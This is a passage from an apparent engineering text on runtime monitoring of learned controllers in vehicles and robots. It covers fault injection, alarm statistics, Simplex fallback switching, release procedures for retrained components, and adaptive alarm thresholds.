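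If the objection holds, however, a match is weak evidence. A model that fits its commentary to whatever trajectory it has chosen will pass the check even when the trajectory is dangerous, so a match should never cancel an alarm from another monitor. A mismatch is also ambiguous on the road, because nobody has screened the statements. A third of Alpamayo's statements were unreliable, and when the vehicle cited in a statement is actually in the next lane, a trajectory that doesn't match the statement may be correct.

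## Testing the monitor and deciding how to respond to an alarm

Engineers can test a monitor by deliberately causing the faults it should detect, which is called fault injection. They also have to decide what the machine should do after an alarm, which depends on how many alarms are real and how much time each one leaves to respond.

### Injecting faults

A simple way to inject faults is to place a program between two components. *ROS Help Desk* (2025), a paper on diagnosing errors in robots that run ROS, describes one that intercepts camera or lidar messages and corrupts, delays or drops some of them at a chosen rate. The components on either side stay unchanged.

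| Fault | One way to inject it | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold each camera message for 150 milliseconds | Data age |
| Dropped messages | Discard everything from one sensor for a second | Data age, which grows until the next message |
| Clock offset | Add 100 milliseconds to every time stamp from one computer | An exchange of messages between the two computers |
| Biased output | Move every detected object half a metre to the left | Disagreement with another sensor |
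| Mismatched model versions | Run a retrained detector with the old planner | Version numbers in the trace |

The injection program must keep the original time stamp when it delays a message. If it adds a new stamp, the data looks fresh and the test covers a false time stamp instead of a delay.

*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), a paper on software for a driverless racing car, adds random noise and repeats values for a set number of messages. A repeated value with a fresh time stamp passes an age check, so only a check on content can detect it. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests that connect real computing hardware to simulated driving scenes, shift the assumed positions of sensors, and flip single bits in the processors' registers.

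Engineers should also inject faults in combination, because one fault can hide another. Suppose the age limit is 200 milliseconds and a delay makes the data 250 milliseconds old. The monitor detects the delay if it is the only fault. But if the sender's clock also runs 100 milliseconds ahead, the computed age is only 150 milliseconds and the monitor raises no alarm.

Testing combinations of faults quickly becomes time-consuming. Five faults at three severities give 15 single tests and 90 pairs. Running 60 two-minute trials of each would take 210 hours. Engineers on the AFTI/F-16 faced the same problem, and *Design Implications From AFTI/F-16 Flight Test* (Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall, 1984) recommends an automated system that runs the tests and examines the results. Engineers also need to control timing. The AFTI/F-16 engineers could not at first set or measure the skew between computers,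 so they had to repeat a test until the fault happened to reappear.

### The F-8 and HiMAT

According to Regenie and colleagues, the engineers of NASA's F-8 tested its synchronisation by measuring how long its three main computers took to synchronise and how far apart in time they left the synchronisation routine. The skew was typically under 10 microseconds, a tiny part of the 20-millisecond cycle.

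Early tests also showed that one computer occasionally lost synchronisation, and that all three sometimes failed to synchronise when switched on. The synchronisation routine ran at a point in the program whose timing varied, so the engineers changed the software. Measuring only the typical skew would have missed this fault, so engineers should also record the largest skew and every failure to synchronise. Later tests used unusual sequences of operations and mostly exposed errors in how the computers recovered from a restart. Tests of a learned controller should also restart a component in the middle of a run.

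HiMAT, a remotely piloted aircraft, had two decoders for radio commands from the ground. One of them failed in flight, which changed how the system filtered the signals. The onboard computer then rejected the automatic command sequence for lowering the landing gear, and the aircraft landed on a lakebed with its gear up. If the other decoder had failed, the filtering would not have changed and the error might have remained hidden.

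A test of the landing gear with both decoders working would probably have passed. To find the error, engineers would have had to run the whole landing sequence with each decoder disabled in turn. Regenie and colleagues conclude that only tests of the complete system, used as it will be in flight, can detect such problems. But HiMAT's engineers had tested the complete system before flight, with the actual hardware and software, and still missed this error. Such tests therefore also need to cover the right faults and run long enough for their effects to appear. For a self-driving car, engineers might delay the images from one camera and then let the car complete a lane change that depends on them.

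### Detection, false alarms and time

Four measurements describe how well a monitor works:

- The detection rate is the share of injected faults that cause an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the number of alarms per hour in runs without faults.
- The warning time is the time from the alarm to the harm that would follow if nothing responded.
- The monitor's own delay is the time from the arrival of data that shows the fault to the alarm.

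Engineers can measure warning time by running the fault in a simulator with the response switched off. Suppose the fault begins at 10.0 seconds, the monitor raises an alarm at 10.6, and the car hits an obstacle at 13.0. The warning time is 2.4 seconds, so if the car needs 2.1 seconds to stop, it has 0.3 seconds to spare. An alarm at 11.0 would leave only 2.0 seconds, so it should count as a missed fault. The average warning time across many runs can be long enough even when some alarms come too late.

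The monitor's delay includes computing time and any deliberate waiting. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports computing times for a program that decides when a wheeled robot should change controllers. Over 81,749 decisions, the program took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision and at most 4.13 milliseconds, in a control cycle of 50 milliseconds. A longer test might include a slower decision. A rule that waits until a disagreement has lasted 200 milliseconds adds far more delay than even the slowest decision measured.

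Engineers should measure the delay on the real computer while its other programs are running. As Yano and Azumi point out, the part of ROS that decides when each task runs also affects the timing.

### Sixty trials without a miss

Suppose engineers inject a fault in 60 independent trials and the monitor detects it every time. If the monitor really misses a share p of such faults, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting the probability to 5% gives the exact version of the 3/n limit used earlier for shared failures:

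p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

After 60 trials without a miss, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 5%. A monitor that misses one fault in 20 would still pass all 60 trials almost 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the engineers would need 299 trials without a miss. A single miss in 60 trials would raise the upper limit from about 5% to 7.7%.

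The trials should vary the scene, the speed, and the timing and size of the fault, because sixty repetitions of the same delay in the same recorded street are not independent. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of fault that the engineers injected.

### How many alarms are real

Now suppose that 1% of runs fail, that the monitor detects 90% of the failures, and that it raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 10,000 runs, the expected results are:

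| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 |
| Successful runs | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. Detecting every failure would raise that share only to 17%, because most of the alarms come from the much larger number of successful runs. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share to about 65%. The 5% rate may not look high, because if each run lasts half an hour, it amounts to one false alarm in about ten hours.

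Fault-injection tests can mislead engineers about the share of alarms that are real. If half the test runs contain a fault that causes failure, about 95% of the same monitor's alarms will be real. Engineers therefore need to estimate how often failures occur in normal use.

An alarm that is real 15% of the time can still justify a response, because the chance of failure is 1% before the alarm and 15% after it. There are 5.5 false alarms for each real one, so a response that always prevents the failure is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one failure outweighs the harm from 5.5 unnecessary responses. Briefly slowing down will often pass this test, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not.

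### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | The disagreement cannot cause harm soon | It does not protect the current run |
| Slow down | More time or distance would make the fault harmless | Following traffic may not expect it |
| Discard the suspect output | The monitor has located the fault and a substitute exists | The monitor may have blamed a healthy component |
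| Hand over to a person | The person is ready and has enough time | The person may not understand the situation |
| Switch to a fallback controller | The learned controller can no longer be trusted and the fallback can still recover | The switch may itself cause a failure |

A machine can combine several of these responses. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a small rover that can travel at about 3 metres a second. As obstacles come closer, its monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover. The neural network can take control again only after a person acknowledges the stop.

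Discarding an output requires a plan for what replaces it. The F-8's software used the middle value of three working sensors, or the average of two if one had failed. If two had failed, it used a default value and switched off the functions that needed the sensor. Switching off those functions matters because a driving planner that kept running on a default such as "no obstacle" would continue as if the road were empty.

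ROS 2 has no central fault manager. According to *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (2026), components can monitor the state of their communications and supply default values themselves. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a component instead report its output as "unknown" or degraded, so that the components that read it can respond.

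People often can't be relied on as a last resort when only seconds remain, as the Tempe crash showed. They may also receive confusing information. In one AFTI/F-16 flight test, each of the three computers reported that the other two had failed, and the pilot could not tell what was happening or reset the system. Ishmael and colleagues add that false warnings made the system seem less reliable while its computers were still working. If only 15% of alarms are real, people may start to ignore them. People are better at deciding whether a stopped machine may restart, as with Nesti and colleagues' rover.

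### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, combines a high-performance controller with a simpler fallback controller that engineers can analyse more thoroughly. A decision module chooses which one controls the machine. The high-performance controller can be a neural network because the safety argument does not depend on how that controller works.

The argument depends on the recoverable region R, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the machine back without breaking a safety limit. In each cycle, the decision module predicts the state x′ that would follow from the learned controller's next command. It then applies this rule:

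- If x′ is in R, use the learned controller's command.
- Otherwise, switch to the fallback controller now.

A state can be safe without being recoverable. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, with a fallback that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car moves 2 metres between checks. When an obstacle is 41 metres away, the fallback can still stop the car in time. If the learned controller keeps the same speed until the next check, the obstacle will be 39 metres away. The car will not have hit anything yet, but it will no longer be able to stop in time, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 41 metres.

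If the machine starts in R and each prediction is correct, it always switches to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. The calculation also needs accurate data. If the measurement of the obstacle's distance is 100 milliseconds old, the true distance is 2 metres shorter, and the car in the example may already be unable to recover. The decision module therefore needs its own check on the age of its data.

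Nesti and colleagues also used Simplex to balance a pendulum on a rotating arm. Their monitor combines x, the errors in the angles and speeds, into one number, xᵀPx, where P is a matrix of weights. This number is 0 when the pendulum is balanced, and the fallback should be able to recover from any state where the number is below 1. The monitor also checks that the neural network's output is fresh.

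To save time, the researchers checked only the current state, without predicting the next one. They acknowledged that a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the switch. This never happened in their experiments, probably because their estimate of the region was much smaller than the real one.

### When switching breaks coordination

A fallback may be unable to handle the conditions in which it takes over. The AFTI/F-16 had a simple backup with fixed gains. When one pilot tried it at Mach 1.2, the aircraft was so unstable sideways that he returned to the normal mode. The backup also lacked a limit on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a switch during a hard manoeuvre could have caused a loss of control. Ishmael and colleagues argue that even a simple backup needs such protection during the switch, although a pilot can avoid extreme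 conditions afterwards.

They recommend that the main system continually update the backup's gains to suit the current flight conditions. A learned controller's fallback can similarly run in the background with current sensor data, so it doesn't have to find the car's position after the alarm. However, a faulty main controller could pass on bad values, so the fallback should check them, as the Shuttle's backup computer did, or calculate its own.

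The learned controller may also be unready when it takes back control. Its latest action chunk may date from before the alarm, and its plan may still be based on the car following the old trajectory. The controller should discard old chunks and compute a new plan from current data before it resumes.

A monitor with a single threshold can also switch controllers repeatedly. If the threshold is 1 and xᵀPx reads 0.98, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.02, the monitor changes controllers at every reading after the first. Nesti and colleagues avoid this by using separate thresholds, a technique called hysteresis. Their monitor switches to the fallback at 1 and returns to the neural network only below 0.1.

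Engineers can also require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time. They should not set a minimum for the learned controller, because that could delay a necessary switch. In simulations by Jäger and colleagues, varying the return threshold between 80% and 100% of its full value had no systematic effect, so the necessary gap depends on the machine.

When a backup controller takes over, its first command may differ sharply from the previous controller's last command. The F-8's experimental backup started from the current sensor readings and the existing commands to the control surfaces. Engineers checked the aircraft's response to the switch before flight and found no severe jolts, and flight tests confirmed this.

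Another remedy is to blend the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − σ) × u_learned + σ × u_fallback

Here σ rises from 0 to 1 during the handover. Blending can be dangerous when the controllers have different plans. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the blended command may steer straight into it. Engineers can instead start from the last command and limit how quickly the fallback changes it.

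The recoverable region has to allow for the time a gradual change takes. If the car in the earlier example builds up its braking evenly over half a second, it needs about 45 metres to stop instead of 40.

### Recent tests and proposals

Jäger and colleagues tested their decision module on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. In an idealised simulation, they reversed the robot's steering for three seconds in each run. Looking ahead one 50-millisecond control cycle was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The results were much worse in a more realistic simulator and on the physical robot. The table shows the largest distance from the path on circular tracks.

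| Look-ahead | Realistic simulator | Physical robot | Switches to a fallback (robot) | Safety violations (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 3.3 m | 11.4 m | 48 | 27 |
| 250 ms | 1.2 m | 2.3 m | 58 | 36 |
| 500 ms | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 129 | 3 |
| 750 ms | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 70 | 0 |

The calculation of the recoverable region left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A longer look-ahead compensated for them, but the researchers found the necessary length by experiment rather than by proof. By the earlier calculation, even if 70 independent interventions produced no violations, the true violation rate could still be about 4%.

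All three violations at 500 milliseconds occurred when the robot had two fallbacks available. The researchers attribute them to switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. The second fallback was meant to let the learned controller operate over a wider range and to shorten recoveries, but on the physical robot it also added another switch that could go wrong.

Those tests used an ordinary path-following program with injected faults. The researchers then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot through an urban course. In three runs with a look-ahead of 600 milliseconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. There were no comparison runs without the fallback, so these results do not show that it prevented a violation.

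Nesti and colleagues ran demonstrations and did not report failure rates. Their fallback steadied the pendulum after a push. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

Other recent work aims to make interventions less disruptive. In *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design for self-driving cars, a verifiable lidar program looks for obstacles that the neural networks have missed, but it can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) instead sends the violated safety limit to the learned controller and requests a new action. The car uses the new action if it passes verification, and a verified safe action otherwise.

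Bansal and colleagues prove that this method always selects a safe action if three conditions hold. The verification must never approve an unsafe action. The car must start in a state where an available safe action leads to another such state. The safety software must be operating under the conditions it was designed for. Engineers also have to allow time for the new calculation, since the car keeps moving during it.

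Such conditions can be narrow. The lidar program's guarantee covers only obstacles at least kx + b tall, where x is the distance to the obstacle and k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, an obstacle 40 metres away would have to be at least 0.9 metres tall. A car that needs 40 metres to stop would then have no guarantee of avoiding a shorter obstacle, so it would have to drive more slowly.

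Some evidence from a different kind of system suggests that asking for a new action can work. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that checks a language model's actions before they take effect. In simulated missions such as medical evacuation, about four in five episodes in which the monitor refused an action still ended acceptably. The language model planned missions rather than controlling a vehicle's movements, so this rate may not apply to a car.

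A machine can also avoid every collision and still fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose models, with alarm thresholds calibrated in testing. Their work is a research agenda and reports no measurements of such a system.

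## Keeping the checks valid when a component is retrained or adapts

Engineers set each tolerance and calibrated threshold for the components, inputs and computers they have at the time. When one of these changes, the monitor may raise constant false alarms or miss a fault it used to detect.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | What it can break | How it shows in the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
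| Engineers retrain a component | Content, if its errors or the meaning of its outputs change; timing, if the new model is slower; intent, if it makes or carries out plans | The average or the spread jumps with the first run of the new version |
| A component learns during operation | The same relations, in many small steps | The score drifts, even in familiar conditions |
| The inputs shift, for example because of rain | Mainly content, because the components make larger errors | The score usually rises in the new conditions and falls when they end |
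| The processor or numerical precision changes | Timing, because computing times change; content, because rounding alters outputs | The score changes even on identical recorded inputs |

Names for these changes vary. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) use "data drift" for a shift in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and predictions. They note that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers use shifts in a model's inputs and outputs as indirect evidence about its accuracy. A consistency score is also indirect evidence, and any of the causes in the table can raise it.

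When scores rise on the road, replaying old recordings helps to find the cause. If the scores on those recordings have changed too, the cause lies in the components or the computer. If they haven't, the inputs have probably shifted. To tell whether a retrained model or a new processor is responsible, engineers can run the old model on the new processor. They should replay the data at its original speed, because a faster or slower replay would hide changes in timing.

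Small rounding errors can make a check give more false alarms. If a new chip stores each position as one of 256 values between −50 and 50 metres, the values are 0.39 metres apart, and rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.11 metres (the spacing divided by √12). If the difference between two components had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres before, rounding raises it to √(0.2² + 0.11²), or about 0.23 metres. A limit of 0.6 metres would then give false alarms on about 0.9% of readings instead of 0.3%. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) recommends using the same numerical precision in training and operation, and testing on the machine's intended hardware.

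### An improvement that causes alarms

In a hypothetical car, the detector reports every cyclist 0.4 metres too far to the left. The tracker takes most of its position information from radar, and it learned in training to expect the detector's bias. For each image, it predicts where the detector will report the cyclist. The monitor subtracts this prediction from the reported position to get the residual, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the residual is normally distributed, about 0.3% of readings fall outside a limit of 0.6 metres in either direction.

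Engineers then install a detector without the bias. Its reports are more accurate, but they lie 0.4 metres to the right of where the tracker predicts. The mean residual is now 0.4 metres, so the limit on that side is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 1 standard deviation away, and about 16% of readings exceed it. At ten readings a second, this causes one or two false alarms every second, up from one about every 37 seconds.

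Widening the limit to 0.96 metres would bring the rate back to 0.3%, but it would make the monitor far less sensitive to errors in one direction. Suppose the camera slips in its mount and every report moves 0.5 metres to the left. With the old detector, 31% of readings would exceed the limit of 0.6 metres, and the monitor would usually raise an alarm within a second. With the new detector, the slip would move the mean residual from 0.4 to −0.1 metres, and only about one reading in 100,000 would exceed 0.96 metres.

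Engineers could instead subtract 0.4 metres from the residual before comparing it with the limit. That would restore the monitor's sensitivity, but the tracker would still be correcting a bias that no longer exists. If the radar loses the cyclist, the tracker has to rely on the detector and will place her 0.4 metres too far to the right. The residual will then return to zero because the tracker's position has moved to fit the detector's reports, so even an unaltered monitor would stop raising an alarm just as the position became wrong.

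Engineers should repair the tracker, either by retraining it with the new detector or, if they can isolate the learned correction, by removing that correction. Until then, they can shift the new detector's reports 0.4 metres to the left before passing them to the tracker. This restores the error that the tracker learned to correct, so the two components stay coordinated. Engineers should then measure the residual again, since its standard deviation may no longer be 0.2 metres.

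### Updates that made other components worse

Retraining the component that reads the new output does not always solve the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that estimates depth from a pair of camera images and passes the result to detectors for cars and pedestrians. Its depth model outputs disparity, the distance in pixels between an object's positions in the two images. Depth is a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a car 40 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels. An estimate one pixel too low places the near car about 0.26 metres too far away and the distant car about 4.4 metres.

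The researchers trained one depth model to minimise depth error and an improved one to minimise disparity error. They trained the detectors separately on each model's output and tested them on the KITTI recordings. The detection scores below are average precision out of 100 for three-dimensional boxes.

| | Original depth model | Improved depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Average disparity error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
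| Cars, Point-RCNN detector | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet detector | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN detector | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet detector | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The car detectors probably became worse because the new depth model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. The detectors lost only about one point. The new model was better on the measure it had been trained to minimise, but a team that measured errors in metres might not have called it an improvement.

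The result for pedestrians is harder to dismiss, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to noisier data about distant pedestrians, which made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised the scores from 30.5 to 34.2 and from 44.1 to 46.1. The detectors needed different training to benefit from the better depth estimates.

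Wu and colleagues also construct examples in which a component reads two models. If the models' errors cancel out, correcting one model can make the component perform worse. Improving one model may also make its predictions identical to the other's, so the component loses the information their differences provided. A monitor that compares the two models would lose that information too, and its score would fall to zero. Engineers therefore need to explain a fall in the score after an update as well as a rise.

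Updates can have large effects that cancel out when averaged. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of each of a simulated robot's modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, varying only the random seed. In a task where two arms put a peg in a hole, the effect of swapping the reaching module ranged from a 55-percentage-point gain in success rate to a 59-point loss. The average change over all swaps was not significantly different from zero.

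One version of the reaching module caused most of this variation. It succeeded in 88% of attempts when controlling the whole task alone, while no other module exceeded 32%. Replacing it in its original robot lowered success from 71% to between 12% and 40%. Measurements of how differently the modules behaved did not identify it as the important one. The size of the behavioral difference between an old and a new component is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the update will do.

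Qin and colleagues then tested ways to decide whether to accept each of 48 updates. They counted a decision as correct if it accepted an update that raised the robot's success rate or rejected one that did not. Testing each module alone gave 36 correct decisions, as did testing the complete robot every time. Some of the complete robot test's decisions were wrong because its rule accepted updates that lowered the success rate by up to 5 percentage points. Testing the complete robot only when the old and new modules had standalone success rates within 10 points gave 39 correct decisions with half as much testing. The evidence for this shortcut is limited because the experiment was simulated and only one of the first six tasks had modules that varied enough for the comparison. A seventh task, opening a door, showed a similar dependence on one module.

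### Releasing a new version

A release procedure for a learned controller needs five steps:

1. List the combinations of versions that engineers have tested together and approved.
2. Refuse to start the machine with any other combination.
3. Run the new component alongside the old one without letting it control the machine.
4. Recalibrate the monitor on joint runs of the new combination.
5. Keep the old combination ready, together with its own thresholds.

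Each entry in the list should identify the exact model file for every component, the monitor's thresholds, the software libraries, the numerical precision and the processor. Libraries are included because updating them can change a model's behavior without producing an error message. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on software updates, reports that changes to the default settings of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, can silently alter a model's accuracy by up to 77 percentage points. Four components with three versions each give 81 possible combinations, but engineers need to test and approve only the ones they intend to use.

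At start-up, a program can compute each file's checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does, and look for the combination in the list of valid combinations. This catches an incomplete update that gives a car the new detector but not the matching tracker. Ashmore and colleagues also call for protection against corrupted files and accidental updates. They suggest updating a car while it is parked with the brake on, the doors locked and nobody inside. A machine that cannot stop for an update could have two identical channels, so that one stays in control while engineers update the other.

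General measures of compatibility are not enough for approving a combination. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. If the old model is right on 950 of 1,000 images, and the new one is right on 931 of those and 39 others, accuracy rises from 95% to 97% and the compatibility score is 98%. The score is below 100% because of 19 new errors, which can't be seen from the accuracy figures alone. But if any position within 2 metres counts as correct, both detectors in the earlier example would almost always be correct, so the score would be close to 100% even though the tracker works properly with only one of them.

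Running a new component in the background is called a shadow run. In the tracker example, a few seconds of readings would show that the new detector's reports lie 0.4 metres to the right of the old one's. Engineers should also run a copy of the tracker on the new reports to get the residual for the new detector and tracker together. The extra programs take computing time, so engineers should check the ages of the live controller's data during the shadow run. A shadow run gives weaker evidence about a planner or an action policy, because the new component's commands do not move the machine and it never encounters the situations that its own actions would create.

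*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure on a simulated robot over six rounds of upgrades. The system checked whether each new module kept the old interface, stayed within the existing restrictions, behaved acceptably and still allowed recovery from faults. It then tested the module in isolation and in a shadow run before activating it. Installing every upgrade immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the procedure, task success was 67.4% and no activation was unsafe. The shadow runs exposed regressions that the isolated tests had missed, and these made up 40% of all regressions.

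Returning to the old version worked in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour deteriorated after activation, so engineers should test the rollback as carefully as the update. They also need to restore the matching components together. Restoring the biased detector but keeping a tracker trained for the new one would recreate the original mismatch in the opposite direction.

Engineers can often recalibrate by replaying old sensor recordings through the new detector and tracker instead of driving the calibration runs again. This doesn't work for a new planner, because a different plan would have led to different images. If the new threshold is much higher than the old one, engineers should find out why before they release the update.

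### When the interface carries learned vectors

Retraining a model can change the meaning of every entry in the vectors that it outputs. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that components which read such vectors normally need retraining after each update, and that the transition can take months. Its remedy is a matrix W, learned from examples, that converts each new vector into an approximation of the old one:

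W × new vector ≈ old vector

The other components can then keep working without retraining, and the job-matching service showed no loss of performance in tests. Another approach is to train the new model so that its vectors stay directly comparable with the old ones. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) explains that researchers developed such training for image search, to avoid reprocessing a whole image collection after an update.

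Neither source tests a controller. An approximation that is good enough for ranking jobs may still lose small differences that affect a robot's control. Engineers would need to test the converted vectors on the robot's own tasks and recalibrate any distance limits.

### Why a conformal guarantee fails after a change

An update that raises every score breaks exchangeability, which split conformal calibration assumes. New successful runs then tend to score higher than the calibration runs, so the calculated false-alarm rate no longer applies.

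Suppose the largest disagreement in each healthy run follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1, and calibration gives a threshold of 0.68 metres. About 3.6% of healthy runs then trigger a false alarm. If an update raises the mean to 0.6 metres, the false-alarm rate rises to 21%. If the update instead lowers the mean to 0.4 metres, the rate falls to about 0.3%. That is still below its limit, but an error must now add 0.28 metres to a typical run's largest disagreement to trigger an alarm, compared with 0.18 before.

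When only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can sometimes reweight the calibration runs, a method Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues described in 2019. If 20% of the calibration runs were in rain but 50% of current runs are, each rainy calibration run gets a weight of 50/20 = 2.5 and each dry one 50/80 = 0.625. Engineers then choose the threshold from the weighted scores. This works only if current rainy runs have scores similar to earlier rainy runs, and likewise for dry runs, so the method cannot correct for a retrained component.

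### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that keep changing. Let α be the desired share of runs with alarms, and αₜ the level from which the monitor calculates its threshold for run t. The value errₜ is 1 if the run's score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. After each run, the monitor updates the level with a step size γ:

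αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each alarm lowers the level by 0.0095, which raises the threshold or leaves it unchanged. Each run without an alarm raises the level by 0.0005, so 19 such runs cancel the effect of one alarm.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T runs:

average of errₜ − α = (α₁ − α at run T + 1) / (γT)

The level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the threshold is infinite, so no run can raise an alarm and the level rises again. At 1 or above, every run raises an alarm and the level falls. The difference between the actual and desired alarm rates is therefore at most

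(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If the level starts at 0.05, this bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 runs and about 1 point after 10,000.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of scores, exchangeable or not, because it depends only on the update rule. This is also a weakness for a fault monitor, because the long-run alarm rate approaches 5% whether the machine is healthy or has a fault that keeps getting worse.

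Suppose a monitor calculates its threshold from the 50 most recent runs, and a loosening camera mount raises the largest disagreement by 1 centimetre per run, starting from 0.50 metres, so every run sets a new record. The first four runs raise alarms, which lower the level from 0.05 to 0.012. At that level, the conformal formula requires the 51st smallest of 50 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the next 16 runs pass regardless of their scores. From then on, the monitor raises one alarm every 20 runs, which is exactly the desired rate. After 100 runs, it has raised eight alarms and the disagreement has reached 1.5 metres.

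Real scores vary more from run to run, so the pattern would be less regular. Updating the level only after successful runs would not solve the problem either, because the car may complete many trips safely while the mount gradually loosens.

### A fixed outer limit

Engineers can stop an adapting threshold from accepting ever larger errors by adding a fixed outer limit L:

threshold = min(adaptive threshold, L)

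Engineers should set L according to what the next component needs, such as the 1-metre limit on the predictor's error, and change it only through the release procedure. In the camera example, with L at 1 metre, every run from the 51st onwards would raise an alarm. The alarm rate would then rise far above 5%, as it should when the fault makes the data unfit for use.

The outer limit does not catch every harmful adaptation. In the tracker example, a threshold that adapted to keep false alarms at 0.3% would settle near 0.96 metres. It would stay below L, but the adaptation would have made the wrong repair automatically. A second fixed limit, on the average residual over several minutes, would reveal the mismatch. If that limit were 0.1 metres, an average of 0.4 metres would exceed it. Engineers should also record the adaptive threshold, because a steady rise over several weeks is evidence of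 a fault even if alarms remain rare.

### Controllers that learn during operation

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that adjusted its control commands in flight, to keep the aircraft controllable if it was damaged. In one set of tests, engineers simulated a failure by freezing a stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but also tended to cause oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's own corrections kept the aircraft rocking. Checking pitch alone would have missed this problem, so a monitor for such a controller should check each motion separately.

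Recent work on checking the learning process itself has mostly been done in simulation. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose monitors for programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. One monitor checks whether the program has gathered enough experience. It records every situation, action, result and reward, and uses these records to estimate how much reward the current policy will earn from each situation, along with the bias and standard deviation of those estimates. In their example, learning is sufficient when the bias is below 5% of the expected reward and the standard deviation below 2% in every situation. A second monitor estimates how close the current policy is to the best possible one.

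Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho illustrate the method with a fictional program that schedules police patrols. It has 18 situations and three actions, and the monitor cannot return a result until the program has tried all 54 situation-action pairs at least once. A car described by five quantities with 20 levels each would have 3.2 million situations, some too dangerous to try. The monitor checks only whether the program has learned its task, so a policy could pass and still act on stale data or conflict with the planner.

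Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest verifying adaptive components during operation and static ones only once, at design time. The distinction is necessary because each of their proofs about a region of a network's inputs applies to one set of weights, so it no longer covers the network once learning changes those weights.

A monitor can also supply data for repairing a controller. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, pair a neural policy with a second network, the barrier function B. B should be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. While B is zero or positive, its rate of change plus its current value must be at least zero, so the closer B is to zero, the more slowly it can fall. If these conditions hold everywhere, the machine cannot reach an unsafe state.

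The monitor estimates the rate of change from successive readings. If B falls from 0.50 to 0.44 in a tenth of a second, the rate is −0.6 per second. Adding the current value gives −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, which breaks the condition even though the machine is still safe. The monitor collects such states, and the researchers retrain both networks on them.

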